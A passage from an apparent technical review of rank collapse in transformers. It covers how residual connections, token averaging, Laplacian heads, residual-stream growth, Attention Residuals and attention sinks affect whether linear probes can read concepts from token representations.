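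A further experiment followed many inputs through 512 untrained blocks to see whether their representations became alike. With one weight matrix and ReLU in each block, they converged almost completely to a single direction. ReLU's outputs are never negative, so every block pushed all inputs the same way. The usual design has a second matrix after ReLU, which turns each block's push in a different random direction. With this design, the strongest direction held about 70% of the total squared size, and the rest stayed spread over many directions. Even the near-complete convergence in the one-matrix design might not stop a linear probe from working, because the probe's offset can cancel a vector that all inputs share. For the probe to fail, the remaining differences between inputs would have to become too small to detect reliably.

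### Stronger residual connections

Arangath Joseph and colleagues proved a guarantee for networks that normalise each token after the addition and multiply the old vector by an adjustable strength $\lambda$. They call this a lambda-skip connection. If $\lambda$ is large enough and the tokens start far enough apart, then after $K$ layers

$$\mu(X^{(K)})^2 \ge a^K \mu(X^{(0)})^2.$$

The number $a$ is below one and approaches one as $\lambda$ grows. The guarantee therefore limits how fast token deviation can shrink, which is useful at a fixed depth, but it doesn't rule out collapse as depth increases.

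It also requires very large strengths. For 128 tokens of width 768 and a value matrix that preserves lengths, $a = 0.9$ requires a $\lambda$ of about 5,800. At the ordinary strength of 1, the guarantee would allow the squared deviation to shrink by a factor of about 100,000 in every layer. Arangath Joseph and colleagues call the condition too conservative, because much smaller strengths prevented collapse in their experiments.

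Most of those experiments used Mamba-2, a language model that has a recurrent block in place of attention. The gates that normally regulate each block's output were removed from an already trained model, residual connections of various strengths were added, and the model was run on Wikipedia excerpts. Tokens collapsed at small strengths and even at $\lambda = 1$, but not at larger strengths. As with the altered BERT, a model trained this way from the start might behave differently.

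Negative strengths kept tokens further apart than positive ones in Mamba-2 and ALBERT. Arangath Joseph and colleagues compare this to negative feedback, a comparison the eigenvalue formula makes more exact. With strength $\lambda$, the growth factor becomes $\lambda + \lambda_H \lambda_A$. If $\lambda = -1$ and $\lambda_H = 0.5$, the factor is −0.5 for the shared part and −0.9 for the difference. These have the same sizes as the factors for $\lambda_H = -0.5$ with an ordinary residual connection. Arangath Joseph and colleagues also proved that, in a two-token example based on a recurrent block, the tokens eventually merge for every $\lambda$ above −1.5, however large. They stay apart below −1.5.

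### Do residual connections almost always prevent collapse?

Cirrincione makes a much stronger claim, that residual connections "generically obstruct" rank collapse even without MLPs. According to the theorem, if the weights are fixed, adding the output of attention raises the rank of almost every input whose rank is below the maximum. "Almost every" here means that the exceptions have measure zero, or no volume, in the space of all token matrices.

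But the matrices with less than full rank already have measure zero in that space. If the entries of a matrix are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability that it has less than full rank is zero. The exceptions to any statement about these matrices therefore have measure zero too. As stated, the theorem establishes nothing about collapse, because one could prove in the same way that a residual connection lowers the rank of almost every such input.

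A meaningful version would compare matrices of a given low rank only with each other. Cirrincione's proof contains a useful example for this, in which a rank-one matrix gains rank. Such a version would probably hold for most weights, but not all. If $W$ is half the identity matrix, a layer multiplies $X$ by $I + \tfrac12 A$, which is always invertible, so the rank never changes.

Even the repaired version would not cover the most important case, complete collapse. If all tokens are identical, attention adds the same vector to each, so they stay identical whatever the weights are. Neither a residual connection nor an MLP can therefore reverse complete collapse.

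The theorem also relies on exact rank, which is a poor measure of collapse here too. If $W$ is half the identity matrix and attention uses the two-token matrix from the earlier example, two tokens in two dimensions can keep a rank of two at every layer while their relative difference falls to 2.4% of its starting value in 12 layers.

Cirrincione reaches one correct conclusion, that residual connections stop the doubly exponential collapse of the 2021 theorem. Without them, a small deviation $r$ shrinks to the order of $r^3$ in each layer. A residual connection adds the layer's input to its output, which preserves the old deviation almost unchanged. The tokens can then become relatively more alike only as fast as the vector they share grows, and that growth is at most exponential if the weights are bounded.

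## Whether a concept survives when tokens become alike: a worked example

Growth rates determine whether tokens become alike, but not whether a probe can still find a concept in them. A small example shows that the same averaging can make one concept easier to read and erase another. Its numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and don't come from a trained model.

Write the tokens of one text as $X = \mathbf{1}m^\top + R$, where $m$ is the average token and each row of $R$ is one token's deviation from it. Attention without a residual connection or value matrix multiplies $X$ by a matrix $P$ of attention weights. Each row of $P$ sums to one, so $P\mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1}$ and

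$$PX = \mathbf{1}m^\top + PR.$$

The shared part passes through unchanged, and the averaging acts only on the deviations. (If some tokens receive more attention than others, as under a causal mask, $PR$ can have an average of its own, which then shifts the average token.)

Suppose the text has 16 tokens, and each layer replaces every token's vector with half of that vector plus half of the average of all 16. The tokens' deviations from the average sum to zero, so each layer halves them ($PR = \tfrac12 R$). After ten layers, $1/1024$ of each deviation is left, or about 0.001.

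### Three concepts in one text

Each concept below has the value +1 or −1, and each token stores it as a single number with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The best possible probe is right 84% of the time at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 and 98% at a ratio of 2, and it does no better than chance at 0.

- **Language.** Every token carries the same value, say +1 for French and −1 for English.
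- **Part of speech.** Eight tokens are nouns (+1) and eight are verbs (−1). The probe has to classify each token from its own vector.
- **Negation.** One early token carries +1 if it is the word "not" and −1 otherwise. The other tokens carry only noise, and the probe reads the last one.

After $L$ layers, the noise at each token has variance $\tfrac{1}{16} + \tfrac{15}{16}\cdot 4^{-L}$. The table lists the resulting signal-to-noise ratios.

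| Layers | Deviation left | Language | Part of speech | Negation, at last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.84 | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.87 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 3.60 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 3.97 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 4.00 | 0.004 | 0.25 |

Averaging makes it much easier for the probe to tell which language the text is in. The signal is the same at every token, so averaging doesn't change it, but the independent noise at the 16 tokens partly cancels and falls to a quarter of its original size. The probe's error rate drops from 16% to about 3 in 100,000.

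Part of speech disappears because its signal lies entirely in the deviations. The signal falls to 0.001 of its original size while the noise falls only to a quarter, which leaves the probe at 50.2% accuracy.

Negation reaches the last token only through mixing, which dilutes it. The last token ends up with a sixteenth of the signal and a quarter of the noise, so its signal-to-noise ratio is a quarter of what the source token had at the start, which is enough for 60% accuracy. For a text of $n$ tokens, the ratio ends at $\sqrt n$ for language and $1/\sqrt n$ for negation, so a longer text makes language easier to detect and negation harder.

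The gain for language depends heavily on the noise being independent across tokens. If the noise at any two tokens has a correlation of 0.1, the ratio ends at 2.5 instead of 4. Tokens in a real text share a lot of irrelevant content, so the true gain is probably smaller than the table shows.

Mixing also adds nothing for a probe that reads the average of all tokens. That average never changes in this example, so the probe's ratio is 4 for language and 0.25 for negation at every layer, including layer 0. Mixing does bring information about the whole text to single positions, which matters for probes on the last token.

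Uniform attention works best for reading language but poorly for retrieving a negation. *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis* (2026) includes a proof that attention with fixed weights $w_j$ multiplies independent noise by $\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}$. After a single attention step, the last token's ratio is $1/\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}$ for language and $w_s/\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}$ for negation, where $w_s$ is the weight on the source token. If the last token puts half its weight on the source and spreads the rest evenly over the others, the ratio for negation is 0.97, almost as good as at the source, but the ratio for language is only 1.94. A model with many heads can use both patterns at once.

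### What counts as lost

The averaging in this example destroys no information. Anyone with access to all 16 tokens could recover the original deviations exactly by subtracting the average and multiplying the remainders by 1,024. Part of speech is unreadable only if the probe is limited to one token at a time or if something disturbs the tokens after the averaging.

Rounding is one such disturbance. Many language models store numbers in the bf16 format, which keeps only eight significant binary digits. The closest numbers to 1 in this format are about 0.996 and 1.008, so if the shared part is 1, deviations of 0.001 are rounded away. They would survive if they were stored in a separate coordinate, because the format's precision is relative to the size of each number.

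Over-squashing can make the last-token representations of two long texts arbitrarily close when the texts differ only at the end. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* that once the texts are long enough, rounding makes these representations identical.

They also asked Gemini 1.5, then one of Google's strongest models, for the last digit of a long row of ones that ended in a zero. It began to answer "one" at around 300 digits. A hint that the answer might not be 1 helped considerably, so the information about the zero was presumably still in the model, diluted rather than lost.

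In exact arithmetic, by contrast, two different prompts almost never produce the same last-token representation in a standard causal transformer. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* for models with smooth activation functions and random initial weights, after any finite number of training steps. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no collisions.

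They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the representations at one layer, although it needs the vectors at every position, not just the last. So a trained transformer normally keeps all the information about its input. But those tests count two prompts as distinct if their vectors are more than a millionth apart, and a probe needs a much larger separation because it has to find one direction that separates hundreds of varied examples.

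### A concept that part of the text shares

With each layer, the language of the text becomes easier to recover from the tokens, while each token's part of speech becomes harder to recover. A concept that only some of the tokens share can become easier to recover at first and then harder.

Suppose the first half of the text is praise and the second half is criticism, and the probe has to classify each token as one or the other. In each layer, a token's new vector is 50% its old vector, 40% the average of its own half of the text and 10% the average of the whole text. The gap between the averages of the two halves then shrinks by 10% per layer, while each token's deviation from the average of its half shrinks by 50%.

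| Layers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 1.00 | 1.56 | 2.04 | 2.20 | 2.15 | 2.02 | 1.32 |

The third layer is best. Before it, the noise falls faster than the signal. After it, little noise is left to remove, but mixing between the halves keeps weakening the signal.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks*, worked this out for large random graphs with two classes of nodes, and were more specific about the best depth than Keriven's proof that some finite smoothing helps. If nodes of the same class are linked with probability $p$ and nodes of different classes with a lower probability $q$, then $k$ rounds of averaging multiply the gap between the classes by about

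$$\Big(\frac{p-q}{p+q}\Big)^k.$$

The noise variance cannot fall below $\sigma^2/N$, where $\sigma^2$ is its starting value and $N$ is the number of nodes. Averaging reduces the noise at a node only while it brings in nodes not yet included in that node's average, and in a well-connected graph none are left after a few rounds. The best depth therefore grows extremely slowly with the size of the graph. The theory accurately predicted the best depth in simulations with 2,000 nodes.

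They also found a drawback of initial-input connections, which preserve each node's own noise along with its signal. On large graphs and graphs with strong communities, the best accuracy was lower with these connections than without them.

*Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising* (2025) describes a transformer designed around the same effect, for tokens that form several clusters, each near its own low-dimensional subspace. The paper proves that every layer raises the ratio of the part of a token inside its cluster's subspace to the noise outside it.

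### Adding a residual connection

So far, the information a token receives has overwritten part of what it held. A residual connection avoids this, and the value and output matrices can put the new information in a different direction from the old.

Suppose each token starts as $(o_i, 0)$, where $o_i$ is its own value and the second slot is empty. A head averages the first number over all tokens and writes the result, $\bar o$, to the second slot. The residual connection keeps the first number, so each token becomes $(o_i, \bar o)$. A probe can now read part of speech from the first number at the original ratio of 1, and language from the second at a ratio of 4.

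After ten such layers, the tokens become $(o_i, 10\,\bar o)$. They are more alike than after one layer by any relative measure, but both concepts are exactly as readable as before. Token similarity can therefore rise because a model has added shared information, without any loss of the tokens' own information.

In this version every layer after the first is equally good for probing. That changes if later layers write other things to the same directions. Suppose each layer adds unrelated material with variance 0.1 to every number at every token, and that nothing moves between tokens until layer 4. In that layer, one head writes the average of all tokens to the second number, and another copies the source token's negation value to a third number at the last token. The best ratio that a probe can get from any single number is then:

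| After layer | Language | Part of speech | Negation, at last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.44 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The probe reads part of speech best at the very start, and the other two concepts just after layer 4. The best depth depends on when the model moves a concept to the position the probe reads and on how much unrelated information arrives there later, neither of which can be inferred from how similar the tokens are.

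Mixing tokens before an MLP has processed them may also erase a concept. Suppose that in one kind of text every token is $(1,0)$ or $(-1,0)$ at random, and in another kind every token is $(0,1)$ or $(0,-1)$ at random. Averaging the tokens gives roughly $(0,0)$ for both kinds, which removes the distinction. If an MLP first replaces each number with its absolute value, the averages are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which still distinguish the two kinds of text.

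Baranwal, Fountoulakis and Jagannath (2022), in *Effects of Graph Convolutions in Multi-layer Networks*, studied graphs with this kind of data. Averaging over neighbours in the first layer severely hurt classification. A single averaging step in the second or third layer let the network separate classes whose centres were closer together, by a factor of at least the fourth root of the average number of neighbours. Both layers worked equally well because an earlier layer had already made the classes linearly separable.

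### The extreme limit

Identical tokens can still differ between inputs, as the language concept does. With enough depth, most of that variation can disappear too.

Dovonon and colleagues derived what the tokens converge to in their simplified transformer with the same weights in every layer. If the shared part dominates, then after many layers

$$X^{(\ell)} \approx g^{\ell}\, s\, \mathbf{1} v^\top.$$

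The growth factor $g$ and the direction $v$ depend only on the value and output weights. Only the number $s$ still depends on the input. It is a weighted average of the original tokens, measured along one direction. If the model then scales every token to length one, only the sign of $s$ remains. A probe could still read a concept that determines $s$, but nothing else.

This second collapse can be much slower than the first, because its speed depends on the weights rather than on attention. Suppose the shared part has two coordinates, which grow by factors of 1.5 and 1.4 per layer, and the concept is the sign of the second. If the two start out equal in size, the second is still 44% as large as the first after 12 layers, and takes about 100 layers to fall to 0.1%. At realistic depths, the tokens of each text could therefore be practically identical while the texts remain easy to tell apart.

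The column of ones comes from the averaging instead. Roth and Liebig (2023) showed in *Rank Collapse Causes Over-Smoothing and Over-Correlation in Graph Neural Networks* that the pattern across nodes in deep graph networks also doesn't depend on the learned feature weights.

Networks without attention can also lose the differences between inputs. In *Batch Normalization Provably Avoids Rank Collapse for Randomly Initialised Deep Networks*, Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues (2020) passed many inputs through plain MLPs with random weights. As depth increased, the outputs for all the inputs came to lie along a single line. Networks with more than about ten layers were essentially unable to learn to classify small pictures of clothing.

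They proved that linear networks of this kind collapse even with residual connections, unless each layer's contribution shrinks with depth. Batch normalisation prevented the collapse, but it rescales features using many inputs at once, which standard language models don't do. The proof concerns random weights, however, and training should favour weights that preserve the differences between inputs that the task requires.

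Once a network has collapsed, training may not be able to repair it. *Force without transmission* (2026) produced a collapse onto one direction in small transformers by weakening their residual connections. Adding loss terms that act on the rank of the token representations did not undo the collapse. The gradient of any such term has to pass back through the collapsed layers before it reaches the attention weights.

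### Laplacian heads: more smoothing, better results

If averaging helps with some concepts, a model might benefit from being able to smooth more. In *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations*, Zhang and Papyan (2026) made smoothing easier to learn by replacing the attention matrix $P$ with $I - P$ in some heads, which adds no parameters. These Laplacian heads compute the difference between each token and its attention-weighted average.

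The identity from the start of the example shows what this does. The shared part cancels, because $(I-P)\mathbf{1}m^\top = 0$, which leaves

$$(I-P)X = (I-P)R.$$

A Laplacian head's output therefore depends only on deviations. If attention is uniform and the head's value and output matrices together multiply the deviations by −½, adding the output to the residual stream halves every deviation, as in the three-concept example. With the opposite sign, it would enlarge them. An ordinary head with uniform attention leaves the deviations unchanged because it adds the same vector to every token.

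Zhang and Papyan trained image classifiers with 12 heads per layer, language models of three sizes, and image models that learn without labels. Within each task, they varied the number of Laplacian heads, kept the training recipe the same, and averaged results over three or four runs. They tested the models trained without labels by fitting linear classifiers to their frozen representations, including a test on segmentation, which requires a label for every part of the image.

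| Task | No Laplacian heads | Best result | All heads Laplacian |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 95.35% | 95.88% (11 of 12) | 95.86% |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 75.12% | 77.04% (12 of 12) | 77.04% |
| ImageNet, accuracy | 81.45% | 82.73% (3 of 12) | 82.32% |
| ImageNet, trained without labels, accuracy | 72.08% | 73.34% (3 of 6) | 72.94% |
| ADE20K segmentation, overlap with true regions | 30.27% | 32.11% (3 of 6) | 30.04% |
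| Language, 1.45 billion parameters, bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.6850 | 0.6790 (15 of 15) | 0.6790 |

The two smaller language models also did best with only Laplacian heads. The improvement grew with model size, from 0.4% at 135 million parameters to 0.7% at 477 million and 0.9% at 1.45 billion.

Tokens did become more alike in the image classifiers with many Laplacian heads. Mean cosine similarity between the patches of an image rose steeply with depth in these models, but stayed low at all depths in the standard ImageNet model. In their last layer, differences between patches of the same image made up a much smaller share of the total variance than in the standard model, and differences between classes made up a larger share. The class label is like the language concept in that all patches of an image share it, so the differences between them are mostly noise for the classifier.

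Segmentation is closer to the praise and criticism example, since neighbouring patches often share a label but distant ones don't. Making three of the six heads Laplacian helped. Making all six Laplacian brought no gain, though results varied too much between runs to show that it did harm. On ImageNet, accuracy also peaked at three Laplacian heads while smoothing kept increasing, so more smoothing did not always improve accuracy.

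The language models showed "smoothing" only in the weaker sense that the tokens' variation fitted into fewer directions. The tokens of a text can't all merge, because the model has to predict different next words from them. Tokens with the same next word also became easier to separate from the rest.

The experiments are good evidence that a model can smooth more and perform better, but they don't isolate smoothing as the cause. The $I$ in $I - P$ also gives each head direct access to the token's own vector, which might help for unrelated reasons. A control that gives heads this access without the subtraction would separate the two explanations.

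## What residual connections do in trained language models

The theory leaves open how strongly trained layers write to the residual stream and whether they preserve what earlier layers wrote. Let $h_l$ be the vector that enters layer $l$ at one token position, and let $u_l$ be the sum of what that layer's attention and MLP add to it. The final vector is then the vector at any earlier layer plus all later updates:

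$$h_L = h_l + \sum_{k=l}^{L-1} u_k$$

Once an early layer has written a concept along a unit vector $w$, later layers change the concept's component, $w \cdot h$, only if their updates have a component along $w$.

A concept vector's share of the residual stream can fall as the stream's norm grows. Each layer normalises the stream before using it as input, so after scaling to unit length, a concept vector of norm 5 has length 0.25 if the stream's norm is 20, but only 0.05 if it is 100. To respond equally strongly in both cases, a layer needs weights five times as large along the concept direction $w$ when the norm is 100.

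This dilution needn't reduce a probe's accuracy, because growth in other directions doesn't change how well the classes separate along the probe's direction. It matters more for steering. Adding a vector of norm 5 at right angles to the stream turns the stream by 14 degrees if its norm is 20, but by only 3 degrees if its norm is 100.

### How much the stream grows

Some of the growth in the residual stream's length follows from addition alone. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) considers layers that each add an independent random vector of length one. The squared lengths add up on average, so after 64 layers the stream has a length of about 8, compared with 64 if all the updates pointed the same way. To overwrite a stream of length 8, the next layer would have to write a vector of similar length.

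In *Transformer Alignment in Large Language Models*, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) followed individual tokens through 38 open models. Each layer moved a token about the same distance before training, but after training that distance grew roughly exponentially with depth.

*The residual growth landscape* compares the residual stream's norm at the last and first layers of 43 open models. The ratio ranges from 5 in OLMo-2 to 2,747 in Qwen3-1.7B and does not correlate with model size. Qwen3-1.7B has only 28 layers, so its later layers must write much longer vectors than its early ones.

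Later layers may still produce output vectors that are too short relative to the growing residual stream. Figliolia and Millidge (2026) give two reasons in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*. Longer outputs require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Normalisation also removes the length of each token's vector from the layer's input, so the layer can match that length only on average across tokens. Their network stores length separately and lets each layer rotate the stream's direction by a controlled amount. It reached a lower training loss than ordinary transformers, with the largest gains in the deepest models.

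Growth might also be useful. *LayerRoPE* (2026) interprets it as a learned code for depth. When *The residual growth landscape* forced uniform growth on trained models, predictions got worse in eight of nine cases. This shows the models had adapted to their own growth pattern, but a model trained with uniform growth might predict just as well.

The same survey also found no link between growth and how well a model performs after layers are removed. Falcon-H1, with a growth ratio of 9, was the most fragile model, while GPT2-XL, with a ratio of 510, got worse only gradually. The survey tested at most ten models, so it could have missed a weak link, but strong growth alone clearly doesn't make layers dispensable.

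### Smaller updates in the second half

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured how much each layer contributes in several Llama and Qwen models. They mainly studied Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and ran most of the tests on ten maths word problems. The length of each layer's update, divided by the length of the residual stream, was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rose again only in the last few layers.

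Csordás and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each update and the residual stream. It was near zero in the first layer, mostly positive in the next few, and mostly negative in the rest of the first half. Around the middle it turned positive. They interpret negative values as erasing existing features and positive values as strengthening them.

An update can lengthen the stream even when its cosine similarity with the stream is negative. An update with relative length $r$ and cosine similarity $c$ multiplies the stream's squared length by $1 + 2rc + r^2$. With $r = 0.3$ and $c = -0.1$, the factor is 1.03, so the stream grows slightly.

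The cosine also can't show which concepts disappear. An update that only erased a concept of norm 5 from a stream of norm 100 would have a cosine similarity of just −0.05 with the stream. A strongly negative value might instead come from shrinking a large component that all inputs share. Testing whether later layers erase a particular concept would require measuring $w \cdot u_k$ for that concept at each layer.

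### What happens when a layer is missing

Csordás and colleagues then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the updates of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed them substantially, but skipping one in the second half changed them little, so the updates in the second half depend little on each other. Although these updates are small, the second-half layers mattered about as much for the model's prediction as the first-half layers.

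Csordás and colleagues tested how a layer's output at earlier positions affects later tokens by skipping the layer only at the earlier positions and measuring the effect only at the later ones. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few at the very top, so later tokens make little use of what these layers compute at earlier positions. Later tokens might still use what the first half computed there, because skipping a later layer leaves that in the residual stream.

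Csordás and colleagues replaced one token's entire vector at a given layer with an uninformative average and checked whether the answer changed. In an arithmetic question, every token mattered until about the middle of the network, and replacing one after that had minimal effect. So in these examples, the last token has received most of the information the answer depends on by mid-depth. A probe on the last token might find a concept from earlier in the text at about the same depth, if the answer depends on it.

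However, the boundary isn't at the midpoint in every model. In Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers, the early layers seem to process each position largely independently, and the model starts to combine information from earlier tokens only around layer 40. The second half of the layers also contributed more steadily in the Qwen3 models than in Llama.

### Shallow and deep models compared

Deeper models could use their extra layers for new kinds of computation or spread the same computation over more steps. Csordás and colleagues tested which happens using two Qwen2.5 models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers and the other with 14 billion parameters and 48 layers. They trained a linear map from each layer of the smaller model to each layer of the larger one and measured how well each map predicted the larger model's vectors.

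Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 14 of the small model corresponds roughly to layer 24 of the large one. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model mostly spreads the same computation over more layers. This suggests that researchers who choose a layer to probe in one model should use the layer at the same relative depth in another, not the one with the same number.

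The evidence for the stretching itself is weaker. It comes from a single pair of models, and the error measure depends mostly on the largest components of the stream. If the larger model computed a new concept of norm 5 in a stream of norm 100, missing it completely would add only 5% error.

### Entropy before and after the residual addition

In many language models, the matrix entropy of a prompt's tokens dips in the middle layers. To find the source of this dip, Skean and colleagues measured entropy after each step within a layer. Entropy fell only mildly in the normalised input and in the raw outputs of attention and the MLP, but it fell markedly after the residual connection added an output to the residual stream. They conclude that residual connections drive the compression, perhaps by filtering out noise.

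The measurements don't establish this, because they compare different things. The raw output of attention contains only what one layer adds, whereas the result of the addition contains everything in the stream. Two tokens are enough to show the problem. Suppose one has a much longer vector than the other, and each attends only to itself:

| Point of measurement | Token 1 | Token 2 | Matrix entropy |
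|---|---|---|---|
| Stream before the layer | (100, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.001 |
| After normalisation | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.693 |
| Output of attention | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.693 |
| After the residual addition | (101, 0) | (0, 2) | 0.003 |

The stream's own entropy triples across this layer, although the fall in entropy from 0.693 to 0.003 at the addition looks like severe compression. The stream's entropy was already low before the layer began, but normalisation hid this by giving both tokens the same length. Testing whether a layer compresses the stream therefore requires comparing the stream before and after it. Skean and colleagues' result does show that the low entropy belongs to the accumulated stream and not to what individual layers write.

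### The current token and the next one

The residual connection also keeps the current token's embedding in the residual stream, even though the model is trained to predict the next token. In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) argue that this embedding can interfere with the prediction.

They first used the logit lens, which applies the model's output dictionary to intermediate vectors, to find the depth at which the stream switches from the current token to the next one. In one example from Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the vector at "chord" in the phrase "musical chord into" decoded to "chord" in the early layers, to unrelated strings in the middle, and to "into" near the end. Across 1,000 Wikipedia excerpts, the switch happened around layer 17. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B showed a similarly late switch.

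A middle-layer vector may still contain information when the logit lens decodes it as an unrelated string. The lens detects only information stored in the directions the model uses to predict output tokens. A probe learns its own direction, so it can detect information that the lens misses.

Lys and colleagues then trained small 12-layer models in which one layer weakens the residual connection:

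$$h_{l+1} = \alpha h_l + F_l(N(h_l))$$

Here $F_l$ is the layer's computation and $\alpha$ is below one. Setting $\alpha$ to zero made training worse, so they only reduced it. When they let the model learn where to weaken the connection, training selected the last layer. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points on four text collections, a gain small enough that differences between training runs might explain some of it.

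The results fit the proposed explanation only partly. When Lys and colleagues chose the layer themselves, weakening the connection at the first layer worked best, although the switch to the next token happens much later. Weakening the connection shrinks everything in the stream, including context gathered from other tokens. Because normalisation removes the overall scale, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 has the same effect as doubling this layer's update and all later ones. The gain might therefore come from diluting these updates less and have little to do with the current token.

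### Giving layers access to earlier outputs

Several designs from 2026 address dilution more directly by letting each layer choose which earlier outputs to read. The best known is *Attention Residuals* (2026), by the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It replaces the fixed sum with a weighted average:

$$h_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} a_{i \to l}\, v_i, \qquad a_{i \to l} = \frac{\exp(q_l \cdot N(v_i))}{\sum_j \exp(q_l \cdot N(v_j))}$$

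The vector $v_0$ is the token's embedding, and each other $v_i$ is the output of an earlier attention or MLP step. Each step has one learned query vector $q_l$, but the weights also depend on the vectors $v_i$, so they differ between tokens. This attention operates across depth at a single position, so it moves no information between tokens. If an early output contains a useful concept, a late layer can give that output a large weight, regardless of how much the layers in between have added.

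Storing every output is expensive in large models, so the Kimi Team also made a block version. It adds outputs normally within a block of layers and applies the learned weights only to the block totals. They compared the variants in a model with 16 transformer layers:

| What each step can read | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary residual sum | 1.766 |
| The embedding and the eight most recent outputs | 1.764 |
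| All earlier outputs, with weights that ignore the input | 1.749 |
| Totals of blocks of four steps | 1.746 |
| All earlier outputs | 1.737 |

Access to recent outputs alone brought almost no gain, so much of the benefit seems to come from access to earlier ones. According to curves fitted to five model sizes, an ordinary model would need 25% more compute to match the block version.

The Kimi Team measured dilution in a larger model with 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token. In the ordinary version, the size of the layers' outputs grew steadily with depth. In the block version, it grew only within each block and fell back at the start of the next. The block version also spread gradients more evenly across the layers. It scored higher on 14 of 15 benchmarks and tied on the other, with the largest gain on difficult science questions, from 36.9% to 44.4%.

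These measurements show that the design limits growth, but the Kimi Team didn't test whether early concepts became easier to read in late layers. The limit on growth may depend on the setup, since *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) reports that output sizes in the block version still varied considerably from block to block. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) objects that the learned weights become nearly uniform in deep layers because neighbouring running sums are similar. This criticism doesn't apply directly to the Kimi Team's full version, which uses individual outputs instead of running sums.

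The learned weights are also relevant to Lys and colleagues' argument. Most steps gave the greatest weight to the output just before them, but the current token's embedding kept a noticeable weight throughout the network, especially in the input to attention. The models could have learned to ignore it in late layers but did not, which suggests that it remains useful there.

Other developers have taken up the idea. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a language model that uses the block version, with four transformer layers per block. ByteDance's Mixture-of-Depths Attention addresses the same problem but keeps the residual sum. As Turing Post explains, its attention heads can also retrieve keys and values that earlier layers computed at the same token position.

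Attention Residuals would change how steering works. In an ordinary transformer, a vector that a researcher adds to the stream at one layer stays there for all later layers. With Attention Residuals, each layer's input is a temporary average of stored outputs, so a vector added to that input affects later layers only through that one layer's output. To make the vector persist, the researcher would have to add it to a stored output, and each later layer would scale it by a different learned weight.

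## Attention sinks as a limit on mixing

Residual connections preserve what a token's vector already contains, but each attention head can still add information from other tokens. In trained language models, many heads add almost nothing. They put most of their attention on the first token of the text, which is often a special marker with no meaning of its own. Researchers call a token that attracts attention this way an attention sink. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a standard model put 46.7% of its attention on the first token on average, and 83% in one layer.

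*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that attention sinks protect models from over-mixing, in which attention spreads information between tokens until their representations become too similar. If this is right, training produces a defence against the collapse that the theorems describe.

### How a head becomes nearly inactive

Softmax weights sum to one, so a head must always attend to something, but it can keep its output small by attending to a token whose value vector is very short. Suppose ordinary value vectors have length 10 and the first token's has length 0.5. If a token puts 95% of its attention on the first token, the head's output has length at most 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 10 ≈ 0.98, compared with up to 10 if it attends elsewhere. The residual connection then carries the token's old vector forward almost unchanged.

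Barbero and colleagues describe a head of this kind in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the start marker. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start marker the shortest, so the head makes a large update after an apostrophe and hardly any otherwise.

Attention sinks limit mixing only when there is a residual connection. Without one, every token would become a copy of the first token's value, which is how pure attention collapses under a causal mask.

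A head that attends mostly to a sink may still be active, because the sink's value vector may have an ordinary length. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) found sinks with short value vectors and sinks with longer ones in vision transformers. Setting the short vectors to zero hardly changed the final representations, but removing the contribution of the longer ones did change them. A head with a longer sink value adds nearly the same vector to every token, so it barely affects token deviation. If the sink is the first token of a causal language model, that vector contains nothing from the rest of the text.

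### Collapse in long texts

Long texts can cause over-mixing, as can many layers. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) call it representational collapse when two different long texts end up with almost the same last-token representation. In their proof, they compare a text with a copy that has its last token repeated, and assume that the influence of position fades with distance.

They also measured the collapse in Gemma 7B. When they asked the model to count the 1s in a string of 1s, adding another 1 after about 50 digits made almost no measurable difference to the representation. Varying the digits delayed the collapse, and in a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the representations distinct.

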